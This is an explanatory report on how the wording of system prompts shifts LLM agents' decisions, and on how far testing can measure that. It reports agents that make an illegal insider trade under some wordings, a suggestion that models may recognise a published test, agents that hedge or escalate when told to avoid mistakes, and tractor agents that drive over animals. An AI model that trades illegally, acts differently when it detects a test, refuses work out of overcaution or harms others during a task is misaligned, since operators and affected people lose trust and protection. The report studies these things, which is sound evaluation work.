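# How the wording of system prompts causes systematic errors in LLM agents, and what testing can guarantee

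## What is a system prompt, and when is an error systematic rather than random?

A system prompt is the standing text that an operator, usually a company building a product, gives to a large language model (LLM) before the user's first message. It normally sets out the model's role, its rules and the tools it may use. An LLM agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions over one or more steps, such as looking up an order and then refunding it, and the operator uses the system prompt to tell it how to choose. Two people writing down the same policy will phrase it differently. The phrasing can change what the agent does, and the change may recur every time the agent runs. An error that recurs in this way is systematic rather than random, like the error of a scale that always reads two kilos heavy.

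System prompts vary widely in size. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a small research agent for programming whose system prompt started at 13 lines. Those lines listed the available tools and told the model to alternate between written reasoning and action. Ark's software sends the prompt again with every request, so its wording applies to every step of a task. Larger agents build the prompt from parts. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) combines separately stored sections on identity, tools, safety rules and the current session. It loads some of them only when they are needed, so its operator has no single prompt to proofread.

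Deployed prompts also change often. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt for its Claude apps, but not the other versions used when web search is on. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published prompts for two successive models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The newer prompt has a long rule against reproducing lyrics, a line telling the model to avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly", and a rewritten passage on abusive users that no longer mentions ending the conversation. A prompt can also change while the model stays the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 got a revised prompt three months after its first.

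### From text to action, and why runs differ

*CAPO* (2026), a paper on automatic prompt improvement, includes the default prompt for its customer-service agent, which is a few sentences long. The prompt tells the model that it may either write to the user or call a tool, but never both at once. It also says, "Try to be helpful and always follow the policy." Being helpful and following the policy call for the same action when a customer's claim is clear, but they can conflict when the claim is doubtful, and the model then has to interpret the sentence to decide what to do.

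*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes the loop an LLM agent runs. The model receives the system prompt and the user's request. It writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as a customer's name or a date. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result as text. The model reads everything so far and either calls another tool or writes its final reply. The model only produces text, and it knows about a tool only from a short description, such as "Look up a contact by name; returns email, phone, and company."

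A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. In a test for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), engineers sent the model Qwen3-235B one question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on its load, and batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. This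 can change the sums slightly, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is more likely. When the engineers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers matched.

A single different token can lead an agent to make a different tool call, which then changes the rest of the conversation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software bugs. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then continued with "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. It looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place in the first run, but looked through the whole directory and solved the problem in the second. Across the full benchmark, the scores of identically configured runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points,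 depending on the configuration.

Those were open models of modest strength, but better models still have the problem. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer-service agents with a policy, a database and simulated customers. Even leading models of the time solved fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks in all eight attempts. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, partly on a corrected set of τ-bench tasks. They still found only modest consistency from run to run, and they could not set the temperature of the reasoning models because providers do not expose it.

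In Yagubyan's 1,140 runs, on six models from 2025 or earlier, agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (a similarity of 0.87 out of 1) but varied more in the arguments they passed to them (0.69). Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it did not predict failure. That is fair when the argument is the wording of an email, but less so for a refund agent, where one of the arguments may be the amount to refund.

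### Three kinds of variation

The decision rate for an action, such as approving a claim, is the share of repeated runs in which the agent takes that action. If p is the decision rate a given wording would produce over unlimited runs, a test of n runs gives p plus a chance error, whose typical size is at most about √(p(1 − p)/n). This error comes from run-to-run variation, which means differences between runs of exactly the same prompt. Running the test four times as many times cuts the typical error in half.

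Changing the wording may change p, the underlying decision rate. A repeatable shift is a change in that rate that recurs whenever the same wording is used. The difference between the two values of p doesn't depend on the number of runs, so more runs measure it more precisely but don't reduce it. A directional shift is a repeatable shift whose sign could have been predicted from the kind of edit. For example, if adding a sentence about fraud lowered approvals in prompt after prompt, an operator adding one to a new prompt could expect fewer approvals before running it. Averaging over runs doesn't remove a directional shift either, and it can't show whether a shift was predictable. Showing that requires making a prediction in advance and testing it on new prompts.

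Rabanser and colleagues separate the effects of rerunning and rewording by running every task five times unchanged and then under five rewordings of the task instruction. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, so an agent that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent. For rewording, they divide accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. Models differed widely on this measure, and the newest showed modest improvement. The measure probably understates the effect of rewording, because gains on some tasks can offset losses on others.

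### A refund agent under two wordings

Suppose a shop that sells crockery by post runs a refund agent whose system prompt includes the rule "Approve a refund only if the item arrived damaged." A colleague rewords the rule as "Refuse a refund if the item did not arrive damaged." The shop picks 30 borderline claims, such as a blurred photograph or a chip that the customer might have caused, and runs the agent ten times on each claim under each wording, for a total of 300 runs per wording. The agent approves 36 times (12%) under "approve only if" and 93 times (31%) under "refuse if not". The shop repeats the test and gets nearly the same two figures.

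The chance error is about two points on the 12% figure and a little under three on the 31%, so a 19-point gap that survives a rerun is very unlikely to be luck, as a formal test would confirm. With 30,000 runs per wording, the errors would fall to about a quarter of a point and the gap would remain. So for this model and these claims, with the rest of the prompt held fixed, the wording affects the refund decision. If the shop handles 10,000 similar claims a year, the tidied prompt would lead to roughly 1,900 more refunds.

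The approval rates don't show which wording is wrong. If the shop likes to give customers the benefit of the doubt, it might have approved 60% of these claims itself, in which case both prompts are too strict. The rates also don't show which claims the agent approved, so even if 31% is the right rate, the agent may have approved the wrong claims. To find out, somebody at the shop has to go through the 30 claims and write down what the agent should have done with each one.

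The shop also doesn't know what a third wording would do. The result for "Refund items that arrived damaged and no others" need not fall between the other two, at around 20%. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents that choose their own work in public-service settings, gives an example. Under the original prompt, 60% of a Qwen model's runs in an education scenario included a statement that the agent needed an instruction. One rewording with the same meaning lowered that to 0%, and another raised it to 100%. These figures are rough because each wording had only ten runs, but someone who had seen only the 60% and 0% results would have had no reason to expect 100%.

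Rewording sometimes has very little effect. *KairosAgent* (2026) reports that a forecasting agent's accuracy changed by +0.17, −1.95 and +1.71 points in three domains after its developers rephrased the tool-use policy in its system prompt. All three changes are smaller than the narrowest gap that Bjarnason and colleagues saw between identical runs. The tasks are different, so the comparison is loose, but run-to-run variation could explain all three changes.

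### When a shift is an error

A shift in an agent's decisions between two wordings of a system prompt can be an error in two ways. The agent may decide differently even though both wordings give the same instruction, or its decision may depart from what the operator intended. A tester can detect the first kind of error by comparing the decisions, but needs an answer key of intended decisions to detect the second. The second kind can also occur without a shift, when an agent is wrong in the same way under every wording.

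The shop's two rules are logically "the same instruction", but they suggest different defaults to an ordinary reader. "Approve only if" suggests refusal and "refuse if not" suggests approval, and the default decides borderline claims. The 19 points can be seen as a failure of logic or as a fair reading of a hint, and both views have some merit. Either way, the shop never told the agent what to do when in doubt, so the phrasing accidentally supplied a default.

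Studies differ on which changes to a prompt preserve its meaning. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only formatting, such as spacing, separators and capital letters. This makes equivalence easy to defend but leaves out rewording. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) allows rewording if each version entails the other, neither adds irrelevant information or omits anything important, and both have the same correct answer. The last condition is hard to apply to a claim on which reasonable staff would disagree.

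Even careful rewrites of a prompt are not fully equivalent. For *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers generated four paraphrases of a prompt for grading answers. The average pair scored 0.93 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. When people rated whether two of the prompts required the same task, the average was 76 out of 100. The paper counts this as high agreement, but it leaves a good deal of room for a model to respond to a real difference between the prompts.

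The same doubt applies to a larger result. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, found that rewording a question with paraphrases or synonyms changed agents' answers about 20 percentage points more often than changing its layout or order, or adding an irrelevant sentence. Most of the ten models they tested were small or old. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote the paraphrases and a 7-billion-parameter model checked them, so some of the 20 points may come from rewrites that changed the question's meaning without being caught.

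Many edits that look small are plainly new instructions. *The Words You Choose in Your System Prompt* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, compares "avoid making mistakes" with "prioritise accuracy". Most people would approve either phrase in a review. But an agent can avoid mistakes by doing nothing, or by passing every doubtful claim to a human, whereas prioritising accuracy means trying to give a right answer and ranking that above something else, such as speed. According to the post, agents with the first instruction hedge and escalate more and finish fewer tasks. This is one practitioner's report, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence. If the refund agent did behave this way, it would be following its instructions correctly, and an operator who insisted on equal approval rates under both phrases would be asking it to ignore their meaning.

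*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) provides an example of why it matters whether two prompts ask for the same thing. Three models each had to pick the 20 most promising of 127 genes from a fixed table, ten times under each of two prompts. The paper introduces the prompts as equivalent, though Riasat grants that their emphasis differs. In the appendix, one prompt asks for a ranking by effect size and statistical evidence together, while the other asks for a ranking by effect size, with the statistics used only to break ties. Reruns of a single prompt were almost identical. Between the two prompts, GPT-5.2 kept 17 of its 20 genes, Gemini 3 kept three and Claude Opus 4.5 kept all 20. These results don't establish that Claude is robust and Gemini erratic, because a model following instructions could well return a very different list under each prompt, and Gemini's may have been the better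 reading. Claude's unchanged list is more worrying, because on another ranking task from the same table it returned 20 gene names per run that the table did not contain.

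## Is sensitivity to wording real, or produced by the way answers are scored?

Researchers first used benchmarks to measure the effect of wording. In a benchmark, a model answers a fixed set of questions and software marks the answers. If the score falls when the prompt changes, the model may be giving worse answers, or it may be giving equally good answers in a form that the software doesn't recognise, which would be a fault in the test. Until 2025 most researchers assumed that the answers were worse.

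### The early findings

Sclar and colleagues tried ten prompt formats on each of 53 tasks, changing only the formatting. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, and 56 points for GPT-3.5. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the format could decide which of two models looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points, there was a 14% chance that a different format would put the other ahead by at least two.

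*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested paraphrased instructions rather than formatting changes. GPT-3.5 wrote about 5,000 versions of the instructions for 25 tasks, and a member of the team removed the 10 to 16% that were wrong. The whole study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million answers. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another with the same meaning. Replacing the word "excludes" with "lacks" had opposite effects on two sizes of the same model, lowering the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raising that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

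Both teams scored answers automatically. Sclar and colleagues mostly used option ranking, which counts the permitted answer that the model gives the highest probability as its choice. When they matched the model's text against the answer key instead, the spreads grew. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact text matching for most of their tasks, so a model that wrote "The answer is B" where the key had "B" would get no credit. They called this "somewhat strict" but fair.

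### The challenge to those findings

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring had produced much of the apparent sensitivity to wording. They tested seven models (four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates written by GPT-4o. The templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the labels on the options (letters or numbers) and the way they asked for an answer. They compared two scoring methods. The rigid method ranked the options on multiple-choice benchmarks and applied fixed extraction rules to free text. In the other, Gemini 2.0 Flash read the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judged whether the reply matched the correct answer in meaning.

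On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 under rigid marking ran from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 under the judge. That must be a slip, because 12 scores with so wide a range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035.)

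The order of the models also became steadier across templates. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the models ranked in the same order under every template, and a value near 0 means the orders were unrelated. Both correlation columns use the same models. For the last column, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid marking | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
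|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

In the MATH row, the rigid method used algebra software to check whether two expressions were equal, and its scores were as stable as the judge's. So the instability comes from scoring that fails to recognize equivalent answers, and good rules can avoid it without a model judge.

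GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fits this pattern less well. Even with the judge scoring answers, the four open models changed rank between templates often enough that the correlation was only 0.50. Including the three commercial models raises it to 0.90, but they probably outscored the open models under every template, which would make the overall ranking look more stable than it was among models of similar strength.

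The human check is weaker evidence that templates have minimal effect on correctness than Hua and colleagues take it to be. Annotators found the same correctness under all 12 templates for only 73% of questions overall and 52% on GPQA. Agreement across all 12 is a demanding test. If each template had an independent 2.6% chance of departing from the usual result, about 27% of questions would show at least one departure. Some of the changes may also be run-to-run variation, which persists even at temperature 0, the setting the team used. But rigid marking can't explain the changes, because people marked these answers.

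Hua and colleagues' result makes some large effects look doubtful, but it doesn't rule out all of them. In the same month, *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported the effect of changing only the character that separated worked examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, varied by 18 to 29 points in three open models and by 46 points in GPT-4o. The tests used a standard harness with no model judge. GPT-4o averaged 69% across the characters but scored 33% with a question mark, and that one character accounts for more than half of the variance. A change in the form of GPT-4o's replies seems a more likely cause of the low score than a loss of knowledge, although the scores alone can't confirm it.

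Rigid scoring can hide sensitivity as well as exaggerate it. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, scored four open models both by option ranking and by the overlap between their written answers and the correct ones. For all four, the gap between the best and worst template was smaller under option ranking. Ranking counts an answer as correct if the correct option is even slightly more probable than the others, even if the model would have written something else. Overlap with a reference text is also a fairly rigid measure, so part of the wider gap may be an artefact of the kind Hua and colleagues describe. Still, in the samples Sadrieh read, the models had kept to the required answer format.

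Another experiment tested whether sensitivity to wording depends on how much a model can write, separately from how its answers are scored. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one word to the end of 900 questions. The word was polite ("kindly"), random ("banana") or insulting, with three grades of insult. When seven models were limited to a single token of output, accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount in 24 of the 35 comparisons with the unaltered question. When the models could answer freely, it did so in only four. Random words cut the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash from 59% to 46% with one-token answers, and from 79% to 78% with free answers. Most of the 13-point drop came from arithmetic word problems, which are hard to solve without writing down the steps.

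Stray words such as "banana" are noise rather than rewordings, and they were added to the question, not to a system prompt. The result is still relevant in practice, because an agent asked for an immediate one-word verdict is closer to the first condition than to the second.

### Newer and larger models

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, November 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison. It reports how well several systems sorted 12,633 social-media texts in five languages into joy, sadness, anger or fear. Each system was given four versions of the question, which differed in wording and in the order of the options. The score gave each emotion equal weight. Its standard deviation across the four versions averaged 7.3 points for Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, and 1.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

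Scoring can't explain the instability of the small model, Qwen3.5-2B. Only six of its 50,532 answers failed to name exactly one emotion, and its scores were just as unstable when the team read its choice from the probabilities of the four options. The order of the options caused part of the instability. The model picked the first option about 36% of the time, compared with 25% for an unbiased model. Because each version changed both the wording and the order, the experiment can't show how much of the 7.3 points is due to wording alone.

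The team ran all four versions of the prompt a second time on GPT-6 Luna, which gave the same answer in 95.4% of cases. Changing the prompt moved the average score about as much as rerunning the same prompt did. The standard deviation was 0.8 points between prompts and 0.9 points between two runs of an identical prompt.

Another system in the study is evidence against model size as the explanation for this. Strands Decider 2B starts from the same base model as Qwen3.5-2B and has the same number of parameters, yet its standard deviation was 1.2 points. Its developers had trained it specifically to choose among listed options, partly by having it imitate a model twice as large.

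Other evidence on size is mixed. In Sadrieh's study, the two 8-billion-parameter models varied far less between templates than the two small ones. Su and colleagues concluded that scale doesn't help, but in their results Llama-3.1-70B had a narrower spread than the 8B version on two benchmarks (16 points against 18, and 3 against 6) and a wider one on the third (40 against 29).

Training and model generation therefore seem to matter at least as much as size, and changes in phrasing barely affect a good recent model on simple classification. But that task is easy because the model sees only one short text and four plain options, whereas an agent may have to weigh a policy against a customer's story over a dozen steps. Rabanser and colleagues saw only modest improvement on agent tasks.

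### Decisions that need no lenient marking

Hua and colleagues' objection concerns free text, which someone has to interpret before marking it right or wrong. An agent's action leaves a record that needs much less interpretation. In a simulated insider-trading test, the log records whether the agent placed the trade. At the crockery shop, the payment system records whether a refund went out. Strict matching is also part of how such an agent works. If rewording the prompt led the agent to enter "about 12.50" in a field that accepts only numbers, the payment would fail, even though a lenient judge could have understood the entry.

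An average score can also stay stable while many individual decisions change, because gains and losses offset each other. Suppose the refund agent makes the right yes-or-no decision on a share a of claims under one wording and a share b under another. The share of claims on which its decision changes is at least |a − b| and at most the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b. If it is right 90% of the time under both wordings, between 0% and 20% of claims could get a different decision. Hua and colleagues' own data contain an example. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's average accuracy had a standard deviation of half a point across templates, but on seven of the 50 questions that people checked, its answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. That count excludes questions where it gave different wrong answers, which for an agent would be different wrong actions.

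Sadrieh measured how much of the sensitivity to templates is hidden when scores are averaged over examples. Let L be the gap between the best and worst template on a single example, averaged over examples, and let G be the gap between the best and worst templates' average scores. The hidden share is 1 − G/L. It is zero if one template is always best and another always worst, because the two gaps are then equal. It is one if two templates each get half the examples right, but opposite halves, because G is then zero. Across four models and 11 test sets, the hidden share averaged 54%, ranging from 41% to 66% between models. So on average, more than half of the sensitivity came from how particular templates did on particular examples, which comparing average scores would have missed.

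In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) took up Hua and colleagues' argument directly by examining whether model judges, if used to remove the effect of wording from other models' scores, respond to wording themselves. They tested 25 judges from six providers on 880 items. The judges replied with fixed labels, such as yes or no, A or B, or a rating from 1 to 5, so lenient marking could have made little difference to the results. A typical pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

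Each judge evaluated every item twice under each of two wordings, so the team could subtract a judge's disagreement with itself under identical wording from its disagreement between wordings. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop passed the threshold the team had set for practical importance. The task with ratings from 1 to 5 had the largest drop, about three times the next largest. Within one family of models, the number of parameters didn't predict stability.

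Bellibatlu and colleagues also cite a study by Yagubyan, who put each question to two judges from one provider 50 times. Switching between templates with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. A majority over 50 runs removes most run-to-run variation unless the question is nearly a tie, so many of these changes are probably repeatable. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* calls the general pattern the "prompt lottery", in which judgments differ systematically between equivalent prompts but practitioners can't predict in which direction.

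When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a judge inside an agent harness, the software that manages an agent's loop of steps, their estimate of the wording effect became smaller. This happened because the judge's answers already varied so much under an identical prompt that rewording could add little variation, not because the judge had become more robust. A small measured effect of wording in an agent may therefore mean only that the agent is erratic.

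### Training models to ignore phrasing

One way to reduce a model's sensitivity to wording is to train it on many phrasings of each task. Sadrieh compared several ways of doing this, training models on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 others whose tasks they had not seen. Mixing the phrasings together gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, but did little to make the models more consistent across phrasings of the same example. Two more elaborate methods, which penalise a model for treating phrasings of one example differently, gave no reliable improvement on the new tasks.

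Sadrieh traced part of the difficulty to the training updates. Each phrasing of an example produces a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each weight in the model. At least two phrasings of the same example gave opposite directions for 57% of the weights in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Averaging the gradients, as ordinary training does, cancelled about a fifth of the update. Sadrieh's alternative, gradient merging, discards the smallest adjustments, finds the prevailing direction for each weight, and averages only the adjustments in that direction.

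Gradient merging roughly halved the variance between phrasings of the same example on the two small models, which had 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. The Llama model lost some accuracy, but the Qwen model did not. The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights to save computing power. Sadrieh suspects that updates to these added weights must be aligned before they can be merged weight by weight. Su and colleagues tried a simpler version of the idea, fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on randomly varied separators, but the model remained as sensitive to separators as before.

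None of these studies applied gradient merging to a frontier model or an agent, so it is still some way from being a remedy operators could use. It also does nothing to make the more consistent answer correct. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the ordinarily trained Llama model had been least consistent. After gradient merging, the model gave the same answer under every template on four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

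## How far can rewording alone move an agent's decisions?

On some decisions, rewording can take an agent from almost never performing an action to performing it in most runs. The Aithos Foundation, a research group in Amsterdam, measured this with a trading agent that receives an illegal tip. *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, November 2025) reports that for three of the seven models, the gap between the highest and lowest rates of breaking the law across all the wordings was 70 to 88 percentage points.

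### A trading agent with an inside tip

The scenario comes from an earlier study by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. A model trades shares for a company that may go bankrupt. It reads a scripted history of instructions, messages and tool results, in which a colleague passes on a tip about a coming merger and adds that management would be unhappy if anyone found out. The model then chooses its next action. Software checks whether it trades on the tip, which largely avoids the scoring problems that inflated some benchmark results. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the model makes the illegal trade.

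Henselmans and Prinzhorn compared the original text with 36 reformulations, four in each of nine sets. Six sets each changed one surface detail: the agent's name, the company's name, the manager's name, the stock's name, the tool names, or the formatting. Of the other three, one reworded the sentences, one reworded them and renamed the tools, and one changed everything at once. They ran each version 300 times on seven models from 2025 or earlier, at a temperature of 0.7.

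Four of the models made the illegal trade at least some of the time. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reports spreads across wordings of 88.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 71.3 for Mistral Small 3.2, 70.7 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 48.7 for Qwen3 235B. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B never made the trade under any wording.

Changing only the company's name moved Llama's violation rate by as much as 45 points. Llama traded on the tip in 43.0% of runs for Meridian Partners, 53.0% for Granite Capital, 77.3% for WhiteStone Inc and 88.3% for Phoenix Asset Management. With 300 runs per name, each rate has a typical chance error of less than three points, so the gap can't be due to chance. Libert and colleagues also mention company names with a 0% rate, which doesn't fit these four figures, so 45 points is the safer estimate of the name's effect.

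The team also ran the unchanged original in six batches of 300, and the rates differed by only 3 to 10 points. For an agent that breaks the law half the time, sampling alone would put the highest and lowest of six batches about 7 points apart, and of 36 batches about 12 points apart, so run-to-run variation accounts for little of the spreads. Temperature had a larger effect. DeepSeek's violation rate on the original text rose from 5.3% at temperature 0 to 53.3% at 0.6, so the spreads measured at 0.7 may not hold at other settings.

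Rewording sentences affected the agent's decisions much more than changing names did. Libert and colleagues measured this with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the agent breaks the law equally often under every version of the prompt and 1 if the version fully determines whether it does. Averaged over the four models, V was 0.11 to 0.16 for changes to the names of the stock, the tools, the agent and the manager. It was 0.20 to 0.25 for changes to the company's name and the formatting, and above 0.53 for every set that reworded the sentences.

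Reworded sentences are harder to defend as equivalent than changed company names. In the original, the colleague writes that the stock "will skyrocket". In one rewrite it "should jump significantly", and the loss on the holding is 8% instead of 7%. A trader might reasonably find the first tip more tempting. The company-name result is smaller but better evidence of arbitrary behaviour, because nobody has a better reason to break the law for Phoenix Asset Management than for Meridian Partners. The team also edited the whole scripted history, whereas an operator who tidies a system prompt changes only part of what the agent reads.

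### What a violation rate of zero shows

Rewording the scenario made no practical difference to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B. None of the three made an illegal trade in its 9,000 runs of the reworded scenario, so each model's average violation rate is very probably below about 0.03%.

The zeros don't show that these models' other decisions are robust to rewording. Libert and colleagues suggest that the models may refuse insider trading however a prompt presents it, or may have learned in training to recognise a published test. Every reformulation kept the structure of the published scenario, so the results fit both explanations. A rate of zero also doesn't rule out some sensitivity to wording. If a rewording raised the chance of a violation a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, 300 runs would still almost certainly contain no violations.

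The team therefore wrote three new scenarios and tested nine models, most from 2026. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical plant sees a leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In another, a support agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, an agent at a financial firm either answers a question about data policy or sends a link to the policy. Both choices were defensible in each scenario. The team raised the stakes in five steps, used five paraphrases at each step, and ran every combination 100 times.

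At one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always took the action under one paraphrase and almost never under another, a spread of 99 points. GPT-5.4's largest spread was 97 points. Eight of the nine models exceeded 50 points in at least one comparison, and the ninth, Mistral Large, reached 46. These figures are each model's worst result in 15 comparisons, so they overstate the typical effect. Chance alone might produce a worst gap of about 20 points, but nothing near 99. The models that refused every illegal trade come from the same developers as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but are different models.

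The same models were very stable on other decisions. Llama 3.3 had the widest spread on insider trading but a near-perfect overall score on the chemical leak. That score is a geometric mean of four measures, including stability under paraphrase, so rewording must have had almost no effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the data-policy question directly in nearly every run, whatever the stakes. An operator therefore can't judge an agent's sensitivity to rewording on one decision from its behavior on another.

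### Other evidence from 2026 models

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models the same 48 decisions in five forms, including a shorter version, one phrased as a policy and one without listed options. In each decision, the model could carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a file, or do something else, such as asking the user first. The largest change in the share of cases where a model chose to act was 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. The form with the largest effect differed between models. Models that gave the same answer when rerun also tended to change less between forms.

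Some of these changes come from more than wording, because the forms also varied the order of the options and whether the prompt listed them. The models were also judging an action that someone else had proposed. When they carried out the task themselves with tools, they all asked the user less often, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A stable judgement about an action is therefore weak evidence that the agent will behave the same way when it acts.

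*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) provides the main evidence against large effects. It tested four models on questions about what to deal with first, such as an unframed watercolour or a healthy dog in a waterproof coat when rain is falling on both. The researchers paraphrased 262 questions, kept only the paraphrases that two judges accepted, and ran each one four times. They found no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living subject first.

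This is consistent with the Aithos results because the two teams measured different things. The Aithos figure is an average change over 262 questions, which can hide offsetting changes on single questions. Libert and colleagues looked for the largest gap on a single decision. A stable average offers some reassurance to an operator who cares about the total number of refunds, but whether a particular customer gets a refund can still depend on the wording.

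### Changing only the system prompt

The paraphrase pilot in *Read and Ignore* is closer to what an operator does, because it changed only the system prompt. The researchers took two one-sentence prompts, "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task.", and reworded each in two ways. The first became "Do whatever you would like to do." or "It is entirely up to you what you do." They ran the four rewordings on two small open models in four public-service scenarios, ten times per combination.

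In this pilot, the models' main behaviours persisted when the prompt was reworded. Under every rewording, the files that Llama-3.1-8B wrote were either empty of useful content or generic, and none contradicted the records. Qwen2.5-7B usually wrote nothing, and what it did write agreed with the records. The rates changed much more. The share of Qwen's runs stating a need for an instruction went from 60% to 0% with one rewording and 100% with the other. Even with only ten runs per wording, this gap is very unlikely to be luck. If both rewordings had the same underlying rate, the chance of getting 0 out of 10 with one and 10 out of 10 with the other would be less than one in 500,000.

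Another result from the pilot is less certain. In the governance scenario, the share of Llama's runs that produced a file or a self-chosen task rose from 53% under the original prompt to 80% and 100% under the two rewordings. But when the researchers later reran the original prompt 15 times, the rate was also 100%. Chance would rarely produce so large a jump in a single model, although it is a more plausible explanation here because this was the largest jump among ten models. The way the provider ran the model may also have changed. A tester who compared the rewordings only with the earlier 53% would have attributed the increase to the wording, even though the rate also rose when the wording stayed the same.

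*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested longer system prompts with the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum of money with another. Eight models from 2025 or earlier each had $10 to split under eight system prompts. One prompt was empty, three were very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant.", and four came from the commercial products DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The study ran each model with each prompt up to 100 times, spread over ten neutral phrasings of the task.

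Most models usually split the money equally. Switching between short prompts made little difference, except in Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made four models markedly more generous, and Grok's did the same for three of them, but Claude's had no clear effect. These long prompts differ in content as well as wording, so the experiment shows that general product instructions can affect a decision they never mention, but not that paraphrasing those instructions would. Gemini gave away far more when the task called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin", a change that is closer to pure rewording.

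*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer example of unrelated instructions changing a decision. Models drove tractors on a simulated farm, and the system prompt said that the crew's score depended on crops, teamwork and morality. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used a little fuel. Adding four bullet points about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, raised the share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 drove over from about 3% to 18%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from about 4% to 39%.

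The effect was repeatable. Three Gemini runs on the same day spanned 6.4 points, and reruns of both models on the full prompt six weeks later gave rates within about a point of the originals. An irrelevant block of the same length had no effect, so prompt length wasn't the cause. The models that already spared nearly all the animals, or almost none, hardly changed. The change added text rather than rewording it, but operators often make such additions, and a reviewer checking the prompt for changes to its moral instruction would have found none.

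### One complaint in 36 styles

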